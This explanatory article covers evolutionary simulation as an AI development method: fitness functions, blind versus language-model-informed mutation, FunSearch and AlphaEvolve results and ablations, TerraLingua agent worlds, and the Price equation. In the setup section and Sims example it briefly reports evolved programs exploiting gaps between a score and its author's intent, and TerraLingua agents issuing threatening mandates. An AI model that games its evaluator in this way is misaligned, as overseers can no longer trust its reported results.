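# Evolutionary simulation as a method for developing AI systems

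## How evolutionary search works

Evolutionary simulation is a way of developing artificial intelligence (AI) systems that takes its procedure from biology. A computer holds a collection of candidate systems, copies some with small changes, drops others, and repeats this, sometimes thousands of times. Nobody has to work out in advance how the finished system will do its job. The method is a form of evolutionary search, which is any procedure that repeatedly varies a population of candidates and lets some leave more copies than others. It is called simulation because the candidates usually run, or are at least tested, inside a simulated world, where a generation can pass very quickly.

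Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, trace evolutionary search to the 1950s and identify three groups that worked on separate versions of it in the 1960s. Part of the attraction was the versatility of living things, which, according to Holland, one of the founders, "puts the best computer programs to shame" (*Genetic Algorithms*). A computer scientist might spend years on a single algorithm, while organisms get their abilities from evolution, an apparently undirected process.

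### Variation, inheritance and selection

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three principles, none of which is specific to animals. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation). Because of those differences, some survive and reproduce more than others (selection). The offspring of those that reproduce more tend to do so too (inheritance). While all three hold, the population will change. Without inheritance, for example, a fast gazelle's calves would be no faster than any others, so the gains from selection would be lost in each generation.

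Lewontin's principles don't require genes, since the resemblance between parent and offspring could just as well come from culture. They don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in a broth with more than enough food still undergo natural selection if one of them divides faster.

Natural selection doesn't require cells. Lewontin described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put strands of RNA, a relative of DNA, into a mixture of chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced mutant strands, and some mutants multiplied faster than the original. With a substance that interferes with copying in the mixture, one resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. If both kept up that pace for an hour, the ratio of mutant to original strands would grow by a factor of about 40,000.

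The three principles are general enough to apply to software. A computer can copy a file with errors, and some of the copies can leave more copies than others. But the principles don't guarantee a clever or useful result. Spiegelman's RNA got better at multiplying in a test tube because that was all the conditions there favoured.

### A creature that evolves to walk

Suppose someone wants a simulated creature that can walk. Its body is a few rigid blocks connected by joints, and a small controller applies forces at the joints. The program simulates gravity and friction.

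The creature's *genotype* is its inherited description, here a list of numbers for the size of each block, the position of each joint and the settings of the controller. Its *phenotype* is the body the computer builds from that list and the way that body moves. Selection acts on the phenotype, but mutation changes it only indirectly, by altering numbers in the genotype. Some mutations change the walk imperceptibly, and others make the creature fall over.

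The creatures alive at one time are the *population*, and one pass through the loop below is a *generation*. The numbers are only examples.

1. The program fills the population with 300 random genotypes. Most of the resulting creatures twitch or lie still.
2. It builds each creature from its genotype and runs it in the simulated world for ten seconds.
3. It gives each creature a score, in this case the distance travelled. The rule that produces the score is the fitness function.
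4. It keeps the 60 best creatures as parents and deletes the rest.
5. It fills the 240 empty places with offspring. Some are copies of one parent with a few numbers shifted at random (mutation), and others mix the lists of two parents (crossover).
6. It goes back to step 2, and stops when a creature walks well enough or the computing time runs out.

The early winners rarely walk. One might drag itself along by a corner, and a few generations later a descendant with a longer block in the right place might drag itself faster. Improvements accumulate because each round starts from the survivors of the last one rather than from new random designs.

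Hahm recounts in *Designing Naturalistic Simulations for Evolving AGI Species* that in 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures together and had some of them compete physically against each other. Sims represented the genotype as a branching diagram instead of a flat list.

Most of the steps leave the designer some choice. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) lists the minimum that any evolutionary algorithm has to specify: a way to get from genotype to phenotype (or a decision to use the phenotype directly), a way to evaluate candidates, and a way to reproduce them. For selection, a common alternative to keeping the top 60 is the tournament, in which the program draws a few candidates at random and makes the best of them a parent. Middling creatures still win sometimes, but with 300 creatures and tournaments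 of three, the best creature wins about one tournament in 100, compared with one in 300 if parents were chosen purely at random.

Selection is lenient in order to preserve diversity. Eiben and Schoenauer describe selection and variation as forces that must be balanced. Selection pushes toward quality but reduces diversity, which mutation and crossover restore. If selection is too harsh, the population soon consists of near-copies of one early success and the search stalls, a problem called premature convergence. If mutations are too large, offspring no longer resemble their parents and the search becomes random guessing. Most mutations should therefore be small, with an occasional large one. Eiben and Schoenauer admit that there is little theory for finding the right balance, so in practice designers find it through trial runs.

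They also observe that in most real problems, scoring takes up about 99% of the computation because every candidate in every generation needs its own test. They add that a single run provides very little evidence because so much of the process is random. Careful experimenters therefore repeat the whole evolution, typically more than 15 times, and report the spread of the results.

### The contrast with gradient training

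Most AI systems today are developed by a different procedure, called gradient training. A neural network is a large mathematical function in which many simple units pass numbers to one another. Each connection multiplies the number it carries by a *weight*, and the weights together determine what the network does. To train a network, engineers define a *loss*, which measures how wrong its outputs are, or a *reward*, which measures how well its actions turned out. Gradient training calculates (or, with rewards, usually estimates) the slope for each weight, meaning how the loss or reward would change if that weight moved slightly, and then adjusts every weight in the direction that helps. For a loss, the update is new weight = old weight − step size × slope. A single gradient calculation for a network with a million weights gives a million slopes, whereas a test in the evolutionary loop above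 gives the same network only one score, which doesn't show which weights helped. But evolution doesn't need slopes, so it can work on things that don't change smoothly, such as the number of legs on a creature or the lines of a computer program, as long as there is some way for better candidates to leave more copies.

Evolution can also be combined with reward-based training. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) used a population of 150 agents, each with a small inherited network. Every agent first went through a lifetime of 100,000 time steps of ordinary reward-based training. The experimenters then measured each agent's average reward over 100 fresh episodes and took the top 15 as parents. The best two survived unchanged, and offspring replaced the other 148. The offspring inherited altered versions of their parents' network designs and *starting*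 weights, not the trained weights, so they did not inherit what their parents had learned. Evolution in this set-up favours networks that are good at learning, which are not necessarily the networks that perform well before training.

### The main families

Researchers in several places developed evolutionary search at the same time, and the names of its branches reflect who started each one and where, more than any deep difference in method.

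John Holland developed genetic algorithms in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in the 1960s. In their classic form, the genotype is a string of ones and zeros, and the search relies heavily on crossover between two parents.

Evolution strategies (ES) work on a vector of numbers, which the algorithm perturbs at random and moves toward the perturbations that scored best. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed them as students in Berlin, first through physical experiments rather than software. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) dates the decisive experiment to June 1964, when the students adjusted a jointed plate in a turbulent stream of air. They changed all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random, then kept the new setting if it was no worse than the old one and otherwise went back. This beat both textbook methods they compared it with, which were changing one variable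 at a time and following an estimated slope. With one parent and one offspring, it is about the smallest evolutionary search possible. A later project used the same approach on a hot-water nozzle and produced a shape so odd that it took a while for anyone to understand why it worked so well.

Neuroevolution applies the loop to neural networks. Its best-known method is probably NEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) explains that NEAT evolves a network's wiring along with its weights, and sorts the population into species so that new wiring has some protection while evolution tunes it. The field's first textbook, by Miikkulainen and three co-authors, appeared in 2025.

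Digital organisms are computer programs that copy themselves. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, they compete for processor time and memory. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* treats processor time as their energy and memory as their material, and reports that new types appeared that exploited other programs for their resources. Avida is a later system of the same kind.

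Other branches include evolutionary programming (Lawrence Fogel, also in the 1960s) and genetic programming, which evolves program code. According to Eiben and Schoenauer, people in the field have regarded most of these branches as variants of one technique since the early 1990s. Digital organisms are harder to classify this way, because Tierra has no step 3 and nothing in it scores the programs.

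### Three meanings of "evolving AI"

That missing step causes a fair amount of confusion, because people use "evolving AI" for at least three different things.

Evolutionary search usually means optimisation toward a written score. A designer expresses an objective as a fitness function and uses evolution to raise the score. Evolving a creature to walk is one example. Most neuroevolution also works this way, and *Neuroevolution Arena* observes that much of the literature evaluates agents against relatively explicit objectives. Even when creatures compete and their scores depend on their opponents, somebody has normally written down what counts as winning.

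Evolutionary search sometimes selects for something other than the goal. Novelty search, from Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, scores candidates by how differently they behave from earlier ones, whether or not they are closer to what the designer wants. A novelty search for walkers might keep a creature that fell over if no earlier creature had fallen that way.

In some evolutionary simulations, creatures live or die in a simulated world without being scored, which is called survival-only selection. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, built a world with room for more than 60,000 agents at a time, each with its own small neural network. An agent that gathers enough resources can make a mutated copy of itself, and one that runs short dies. Hahm calls such simulations "naturalistic" because agents have to prove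 their fitness by actually reproducing. The designers of Bejjani and colleagues' world still specified much of it, including the terrain, the food and the resources needed to reproduce. Hannun describes a more radical version, emergent evolution, in which even the ability to copy would have to arise without the designer supplying it.

An evolved controller that wins at a game shows that evolution can improve a score that someone defined. It provides little evidence about whether the same skill would ever evolve in a world without scores. Similarly, a lively simulated ecosystem provides little evidence about whether its inhabitants could do tasks that people want done.

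Any of these systems can be classified by where its changes come from and what decides which of them stay. Mutation can be blind, meaning that the chance of a change doesn't depend on whether it would help, or the changes can come from something with a model of what is likely to help, such as a language model that edits code. Selection can depend on a designer's score, a measure of novelty, or plain survival.

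## Blind mutation and informed mutation

The program that evolves a walking creature mutates it blindly, and mutation in nature is nearly always blind too. In some recent evolutionary searches, however, a language model reads a candidate program and proposes an edit that seems likely to help.

### What "blind" means

A mutation is blind if its chance of occurring does not depend on whether it would help. To make this more exact, take a parent and one possible mutation. Now imagine changing the surroundings so that the mutation goes from useless to useful, while everything that physically causes mutations stays the same. If mutation is blind, the probability doesn't move:

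P(mutation | parent, mutation would help) = P(mutation | parent, mutation would not help)

The classic evidence comes from an experiment that Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück published in 1943. When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, a few bacteria usually survive and pass their resistance on to their descendants. Either contact with the virus had made an occasional bacterium resistant, or some bacteria had already mutated before the virus arrived. These explanations predict different amounts of variation between cultures in the number of survivors, so Luria and Delbrück grew many small cultures separately, each from a few cells, and exposed them all to the virus.

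If the virus causes resistance, every bacterium has the same tiny chance of becoming resistant at the moment of exposure. The number of survivors per culture should then follow a Poisson distribution, with a variance about equal to the mean. If mutations happen during growth, the number depends mostly on when they happen. A mutation in the last round of division leaves one resistant cell, but one ten divisions earlier leaves about a thousand. Most cultures should therefore have few survivors or none, and an occasional culture should have a very large number.

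In one set of twenty cultures, they found no resistant colonies in eleven, while three "jackpot" cultures had 35, 64 and 107. The average was about 11. If the counts had followed a Poisson distribution with that average, only about one culture in 85,000 would have had no resistant colonies. As a check, they also took ten samples from a single large culture, and those counts ranged only from 13 to 26. So the variation between cultures came from their separate histories and not from the counting, which meant that the resistant bacteria had mutated before they were exposed to the virus.

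The experiment proves less than people sometimes claim, because it tested only one kind of mutation and the virus killed too quickly for a slower response to danger to appear. John Cairns and colleagues made this objection in 1988 and described starving bacteria that seemed to produce just the mutations they needed. Later research mostly traced such cases to processes like a general rise in mutation under stress, which also produces many useless mutations.

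Blind mutations still have causes, such as copying errors, radiation and certain chemicals. They are called blind because these causes don't favour useful mutations, though a dose of radiation can raise the total number.

Some mutations are more common than others, but they are still blind because their frequency doesn't depend on whether they help. In human DNA, for example, about two thirds of new single-letter mutations replace a letter with a chemically similar one, even though twice as many of the possible changes are to a dissimilar one. Biologists call this unevenness *mutation bias*. It can affect the direction of evolution, because if two mutations would help equally, the more frequent one will usually appear first.

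A harder case arose in 2022, when Grey Monroe and colleagues reported that in thale cress, a small weed, mutations were about two thirds rarer in essential genes than elsewhere. Other geneticists suspected errors in how the mutations were detected. Even if the pattern is real, and mutations are rarer where they would do more harm, it probably doesn't violate blindness as defined above. The protection would cover genes that have mattered for a very long time, and it wouldn't move to a different gene if the plant's needs changed this year.

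The other hard case is *evolvability*, the capacity of a population to produce useful variation. Suppose one number in a creature's genotype sets the length of both front legs. A random increase in that number lengthens both legs, and the offspring may still walk straight. If each leg has its own number, the same change lengthens only one leg, and the offspring limps. Lineages with the shared number will tend to produce better offspring, so selection can favour that arrangement. Mutations can therefore become more useful on average over time, as the genotype accumulates information about what helped in the past. Each mutation is still blind, because it doesn't depend on what would help now.

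Nature has at least one real exception to blind mutation. Many bacteria cut fragments out of the DNA of an invading virus and store them in a region of their own genome called CRISPR. Their descendants use the fragments to recognise the same virus, so the virus has caused an inherited change that helps against it.

### Where changes come from and which ones stay

Blind mutation can be combined with a designed fitness function, because "blind" describes only how changes arise, and the fitness function determines which ones are kept. A genetic algorithm has both, and so does dog breeding, in which mutations arise blindly and a person decides which dogs have puppies.

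Mutation is *informed*, rather than blind, when whatever proposes the change has a model of what is likely to help. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models edit computer programs and an automatic test scores the results. Informed mutation can also occur without a designed score. In the simulated world of *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents gather food, reproduce, die, and leave notes that other agents can revise.

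| | No designed score | Designed fitness function |
|---|---|---|
| **Blind mutation** | Nature | A genetic algorithm |
| **Informed mutation** | Language-model agents in a shared world (TerraLingua) | AlphaEvolve |

Neither the rows nor the columns are sharply divided. A random edit that can only produce valid code already contains a little knowledge about what helps, and a weak language model may add little more. The columns blur because the amount of energy an agent needs to reproduce in TerraLingua is a design choice. Still, the table separates two claims that are easy to confuse. Evidence that language models make better edits than chance is not evidence that a score is unnecessary, and a world without a score may still depend on a very well-informed source of changes.

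### What blindness costs

A small example shows when blind mutation needs many trials and how many it needs. Suppose the target is a particular string of 100 bits. The search begins with a random string. In each trial it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/100, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the parent.

First let the score be the number of correct bits. The chance that a trial flips one particular wrong bit and leaves the other 99 alone is 1/100 × (99/100)^99, which is close to 1/(e × 100), or about 1 in 272. With *k* wrong bits there are *k* ways to improve, so the expected wait for an improvement is about 272/*k* trials. When 50 bits are wrong that is five or six trials, and when only one is wrong it is 272. Adding up the waits for a string of *n* bits gives

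e·n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ e·n·ln n

which for *n* = 100 is about 1,250 trials. (The true average is a little under 1,100, because about half the bits are right at the start and a lucky mutation sometimes fixes several at once.) For a method with no idea which bits are wrong, that's cheap.

Now suppose every string except the target scores zero. Selection has no differences in score to act on, so the search wanders at random until it hits the target. There are 2^100 possible strings, about 10^30, and the expected number of trials is of that order. At a billion trials a second, the search would take roughly 40 trillion years.

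Mutation is equally blind in both cases, so blindness alone can't explain the difference. Blind search is feasible only when partial success earns partial credit.

The search doesn't even need to be random. A program that flips bit 1, then bit 2, and so on, keeping each flip that raises the score, finishes the partial-credit version in 100 trials. Its mutations are still blind, because the order in which it tries them has nothing to do with which ones would help. (This shortcut works only because each bit counts separately, which is rarely true of legs or lines of code.)

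An informed mutator that had information about which bits were wrong could do better still by fixing them all in one edit. Under the all-or-nothing score, however, a failed trial rules out only one string, so the mutator would need some information about the target beforehand, such as that it alternates ones and zeros. A language model that edits code has this kind of information because its training data include a great deal of human programming and mathematics.

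### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, in 2023. FunSearch evolved a single short function, typically 10 to 20 lines, inside a program that people had written around it. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, sets of points on a kind of grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, a new record, although *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) reports that only 4 of 140 runs found one that large.

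AlphaEvolve extends the approach to whole files of code, hundreds of lines long, and needs only thousands of language-model samples, compared with millions for FunSearch. Novikov and colleagues describe the loop as follows.

1. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an *evaluator*, a piece of code that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. The starting program can be very crude.
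2. AlphaEvolve draws a parent from its database of programs, together with some other earlier programs to serve as inspiration.
3. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions. The user can add equations, advice or entire research papers.
4. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage of code to find and a passage to put in its place. The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one for volume and a stronger one for occasional better suggestions.
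5. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, and the evaluator runs the new program. It can start with easy tests so that bad programs fail early.
6. The new program goes into the database with its scores, and the loop returns to step 2. To avoid premature convergence, the database keeps programs that are good in different ways and divides them among partly separate populations.

Step 4 replaces random mutation. It also replaces crossover, because the model receives several programs at once and can combine them. The evaluator serves as the fitness function.

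For most mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for the answer, rather than the answer itself. The evaluator runs each program for a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, and scores the best object it finds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains that calling a language model takes far more computation than testing one candidate object, but a single call can produce a search program that tests millions of them. The search programs can use blind mutation themselves. One evolved for matrix multiplication adds random noise at several points to help it explore. Informed mutation is therefore often used to change a program that itself does a great deal of blind trial and error.

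The matrix result drew the most attention. Multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers takes 64 multiplications by the school method and 49 by a method from 1969. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Other methods already used fewer than 49, but they don't carry over to larger matrices in the way that makes the 1969 method valuable. The program that found the new method was 15 mutations from its starting point.

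Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the improvements were small. In eleven dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Inside Google, an evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and a faster piece of low-level code cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Engineers preferred the job-assignment rule to a neural network partly because it is only a few lines long, so they can read it.

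In a follow-up study of 67 problems, Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. They also reported the failures, even on problems they had tried only briefly. They judged AlphaEvolve best at finding answers within reach of existing mathematics, where nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas.

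The results from 2026 are more practical. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30% by improving a program that corrects DNA sequencing data. For a problem in running electricity grids, it raised how often a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. It also designed quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones and improved known bounds for Ramsey numbers in combinatorics. These are selected successes, so they show the range of problems the method can handle better than how often it succeeds.

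Other groups have built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The Tokyo company Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve, which is designed to use as few samples as possible and needed only 150 when demonstrated on an optimisation problem. Sakana AI also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code, and on Digital Red Queen, in which language models write programs that fight each other inside a simulated computer.

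### What the language model contributes

The most direct way to measure the value of informed mutation is to replace the language model with random edits and leave everything else unchanged. The FunSearch paper reports this test on a problem related to cap sets, where the aim was to build a particular set of 3,003 elements. It compares two language models with a mutator that inserted, deleted and altered operations at random, with five runs of each.

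Two of the five runs with Codey, FunSearch's usual model, built the complete set. No run with StarCoder, a smaller open model, did so, but its sets were still large enough to improve on the best earlier result for cap sets. The random-edit runs all fell at least 240 elements short. They levelled off despite producing more than 50 million programs, about twenty times as many as the language models had.

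That is strong evidence for informed mutation, at least on this problem, because a random edit takes almost no compute, so the blind version could try many more edits to make up for their lower quality. If anything, the test favored blind mutation, because the developers chose the available operations with FunSearch's best solutions in mind and kept having to add missing ones by hand. Random edits still did better than the developers had expected, which they credited to the rest of the system, including the human-written program around the evolving function.

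*EvoMO-SR* (2026) includes a similar test on a different task, finding a formula that fits a set of data. A language model normally revises each formula, but in the altered version the program replaces a random part of the formula with another random part. The language model produced more accurate formulas, both on data like those used for fitting and on data outside that range. The comparison used only five runs on two datasets, but its result agrees with the earlier one.

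A stronger model isn't always worth its higher price. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong language model with a cheap one that cost about one fifteenth as much for input and one thirtieth for output. On a fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but was still much more economical, and beating the published record cost a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Yet runs with only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheap ones. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that the weaker models added variety, although their ideas were generally worse. Blind mutation produces variety automatically, but a mutator that strongly favors certain kinds of changes may produce too little.

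Some of the information in an informed mutation comes from the person who writes the prompt. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to find small examples of what mathematicians call Nikodym sets in a grid of *q* × *q* points. Without a hint, it found sets that left out on the order of *q* log *q* points. They then ran it again and mentioned that a set leaving out about *q*^1.5 points was possible, without explaining how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually sets that left out the full number. For *q* around 10,000, ignoring constant factors, this is an increase from about 90,000 points left out to a million.

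### What the evolutionary loop contributes

The opposite test keeps the language model and removes evolution. In FunSearch's test, the model received the original prompt every time, and the developers picked the best of all the programs it wrote. None of the five runs built the complete set, and evolution was one of the two components that mattered most. Novikov and colleagues ran the same kind of test on AlphaEvolve, using matrix multiplication and the touching-spheres problem. Without evolution, AlphaEvolve did clearly worse on both with the same amount of computation.

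Later tests complicate this. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. The simplest baseline asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. A slightly more complex one shows the model a few of its earlier programs and asks for new ones. The earlier programs are picked at random from those that ran without crashing, regardless of their scores. This second baseline has variation and inheritance, but almost no selection until the end.

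It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. The baseline without score-based selection also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine, probably at much lower cost. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems.

One explanation is that language models had improved. FunSearch used a small model whose individual suggestions were weak, so it needed selection to build on the rare good ones. Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can often write a good solution outright, and a better mutator leaves less for selection to improve. But the type of problem also matters. On the touching-spheres problem, one of the two on which Novikov and colleagues had found evolution valuable, AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres, while the baselines reached only 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. This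 gap fits the idea that selection helps most when a good answer takes many successive improvements. It doesn't prove that selection made the difference, because AlphaEvolve also had more domain knowledge and probably a much larger budget.

Many runs contain fewer such improvements than one might expect. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four open systems, with each run lasting 100 rounds. The best program was typically only six generations from the starting program on the mathematical problems, and only four on the programming contests. Most of the other edits led to no improvement. About 30% of the lines that the language models added were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted, typically about five rounds earlier. An informed mutator may have extensive knowledge of programming and still reintroduce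 deleted code, because its prompt doesn't necessarily include what the search has already discarded.

Many of the edits only adjusted numbers in the program. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their numerical settings with a standard automatic method, using just 24 tests per program. Of the 15 programs they could compare with the final result of the same run, 13 did at least as well. Late in a mathematical run, an expensive language model may therefore be doing work that a simple tuning procedure could do. Edits that changed a program's structure improved the score more often than other edits, but they were much less common than adjustments to numbers.

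The way people set up a problem can matter more than the model or the loop. For one of the nine problems, Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the mathematical formulation so that the search covered a wider class of functions, a change that no search algorithm had produced. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. With the new formulation, every method they tried, including independent sampling, reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

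That kind of setup can be slow. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours to prepare a typical problem, but they were experts working on questions that already had a natural score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that specialists using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. This is difficult partly because evolved programs exploit any gap between the score and what its author meant. Better mutations don't close that gap, and may produce programs that exploit it sooner.

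### Informed mutation without a score

TerraLingua is an example of informed mutation without a score for agents' behaviour. Its agents live on a grid with scattered food and edges that wrap around. At each time step, a language model receives a description of one agent's surroundings, energy, remaining lifespan, personality and short memory, and chooses an action. The agent can move, send a message, give energy to a neighbour or take energy from one, or spend energy to produce an offspring. It dies when its energy or lifespan runs out.

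*TerraLingua* has two kinds of inheritance. Offspring inherit their parent's personality traits with some mutation, which the simulator applies by a built-in rule, much as in an ordinary genetic algorithm. The informed changes happen in notes, called artifacts, which an agent can write, leave on the grid, and set to last for a chosen time or forever. Other agents can read, carry off, rewrite or destroy them. These changes are informed because an agent that revises a note has read it first and has some purpose in mind. Which notes persist and acquire descendants depends on what the other agents do with them.

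In one run, a note ordered all agents to report to a certain location and threatened those who refused. Within about a hundred time steps, other notes declared autonomy and called for free collaboration, and then a new mandate threatened destruction for unauthorised collaboration. In another case, notes recording first meetings developed over many revisions into a detailed plan for sharing energy. *TerraLingua* also reports division of labour and cooperative norms. A separate language model, which had no influence on the world, identified these patterns afterwards from the logs, including which note descended from which.

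It is hard to know how much of this evolved. The agents' language models learned from human writing, which is full of manifestos, protocols and committees, and the models' weights never change during a run. A plan for sharing energy might spread because groups that follow it survive longer, or because language models readily write and extend plans regardless of the effect on survival. A run in which agents could write notes as usual but gained nothing from sharing energy would help separate these explanations.

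## Fitness in nature and fitness functions in software

Biological fitness is an organism's expected reproductive success in its environment, and natural selection happens without anyone calculating it. In software, a fitness function is instead a score that the designer defines.

### Fitness as a summary of births and deaths

Suppose a wood contains green beetles and brown beetles. Birds spot the green ones more easily against the bark, so a green beetle leaves two surviving offspring on average and a brown one leaves three. A biologist who counted the offspring would call the brown beetles fitter. Brown beetles become more common because they are more likely to escape the birds and mate. The fitness figures summarise this afterwards but don't cause it, just as a death rate summarises deaths without causing them.

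Fitness isn't a goal either, partly because the traits that make an organism fit keep changing. If pale green lichen spreads over the bark, green beetles become fitter although no beetle has changed. Birds that get used to hunting brown beetles may also start to overlook green ones, and then being brown is an advantage only while brown beetles are fairly rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* describes this as an arms race in which every strategy for leaving more offspring provokes counter-strategies among competitors, so the list of things that affect fitness has no clear end. A species can adapt for a thousand generations and leave no more offspring than before, because its predators have adapted too.

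### Is "survival of the fittest" circular?

Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in the 1860s, and critics have long objected that it is empty. If the fittest organisms are by definition the ones that leave the most offspring, the phrase means only that the organisms that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. Biologists have sometimes defined fitness this way. C. H. Waddington wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation" (gametes are eggs and sperm).

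Most philosophers of biology reply that fitness is a propensity, meaning a tendency that a thing has whether or not it ever shows it. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. A beetle's fitness is its tendency to leave offspring, and the number it actually leaves depends on both that tendency and luck. If lightning kills a healthy brown beetle before it mates, the beetle leaves no offspring, but it was as fit as its identical sibling. On this reading, a fitter organism will probably leave more offspring than a less fit one, but it may not.

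That gets rid of the plain tautology, but it is surprisingly hard to define the tendency exactly. An obvious attempt is to call *x* fitter than *y* if *x* will probably leave more offspring. A bird that hatches too many chicks is a counterexample, because the chicks may share the food so thinly that they all die. Variation is another difficulty. Suppose each member of type A leaves two offspring every year, while members of type B leave one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two. Yet after ten years, one founder of type A has 2^10 = 1,024 descendants and one founder of type B has only 3^5 = 243. (The encyclopedia, which uses this example, prints 512 for type A, which is the figure after nine years.)

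In 2013, Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey proposed a definition that handles such cases by looking at the long run. It considers every possible line of descent from an organism, weights each by its probability, and takes the average growth rate:

F = exp( limit, as *t* grows, of (1/*t*) × average of ln(number of descendants at time *t*) )

For type A this gives 2, and for type B it gives √3, or about 1.73. The definition works only if the limit exists, which it may not if a population fluctuates wildly.

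Some philosophers reject the propensity reading for traits. *Trait fitness is not a propensity, but fitness variation is* argues that if two traits always occur together, they must have the same fitness, even if only one of them helps. Suppose all the brown beetles, and no others, have short antennae. Short antennae then have the same fitness as brown colouring, although only the colouring hides the beetles from birds when they sit on bark. To find out which trait helps, a biologist has to study the birds and the bark.

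That kind of knowledge is also the best answer to the charge of circularity. Suppose we estimate from past counts that two types should leave offspring in a ratio of 7 to 3, but this year they leave equal numbers. This year's result may be due to chance, or the estimate may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that earlier counts can't show which, because they may have been flukes too. Knowing how the traits affect survival helps. The claim that brown beetles leave more offspring because birds overlook them could easily be false.

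### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price published a general formula in 1970 for how a population's average changes from one generation to the next. Let *z* be the value of some trait in an individual, *w* the number of offspring it has, and Δz the difference between its offspring's average trait value and its own. A bar marks an average over the whole population, and E also means an average. Then:

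Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Cov(w, z), the covariance of offspring number and trait value, measures selection. It is positive when individuals with high trait values tend to have more offspring, and it equals the average of w × z, minus w̄ × z̄. The other part of the formula measures any difference between offspring and their parents.

Take two equally common types, with trait values 0 and 1. The 0s have one offspring each and the 1s have three, and all offspring resemble their parents exactly.

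- The average trait value is 0.5, and the average number of offspring is 2.
- The average of w × z is (1 × 0 + 3 × 1) / 2 = 1.5, so the covariance is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5.
- Dividing by the average number of offspring gives a change of 0.5 / 2 = 0.25.

The average therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Counting confirms it, since three of every four offspring are 1s.

Now suppose inheritance is imperfect, and one in three offspring of the 1s is a 0. For the 1s, Δz is −1/3, so the inheritance part is (3 × −1/3) / 2 / 2 = −0.25. This exactly cancels the effect of selection, and the average stays at 0.5 even though the 1s still have three times as many offspring.

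The equation contains no target value for the trait. It also applies no matter what causes some individuals to have more offspring than others, whether birds, disease or a line of code.

### What the designer's score changes

In nature, traits and surroundings together cause births and deaths, and a biologist may then calculate fitness from those. In the program that evolves walking creatures, fitness is calculated first and determines how many copies each creature leaves. The creature ranked 60th out of 300 leaves about five, counting itself, while the one ranked 61st leaves none, even if it fell short by only a millimetre. The Price equation still applies, but the designer now controls *w*, and therefore the covariance.

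Small decisions about the score can therefore change what evolves. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes Karl Sims's first attempt to evolve walking creatures for his 1994 work. He scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. Instead of legs, they evolved tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over. Some also somersaulted. Sims eliminated these creatures by letting each one settle before he measured its speed.

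In the equation, let the 1s be towers and the 0s be creatures that crawl. If the clock starts immediately, the towers might leave three copies each and the crawlers one, so the average rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the clock starts after everything has fallen over, the towers might leave one copy each and the crawlers three. The covariance is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the average falls to 0.25. The creatures, the mutations and the simulated physics are the same in both cases.

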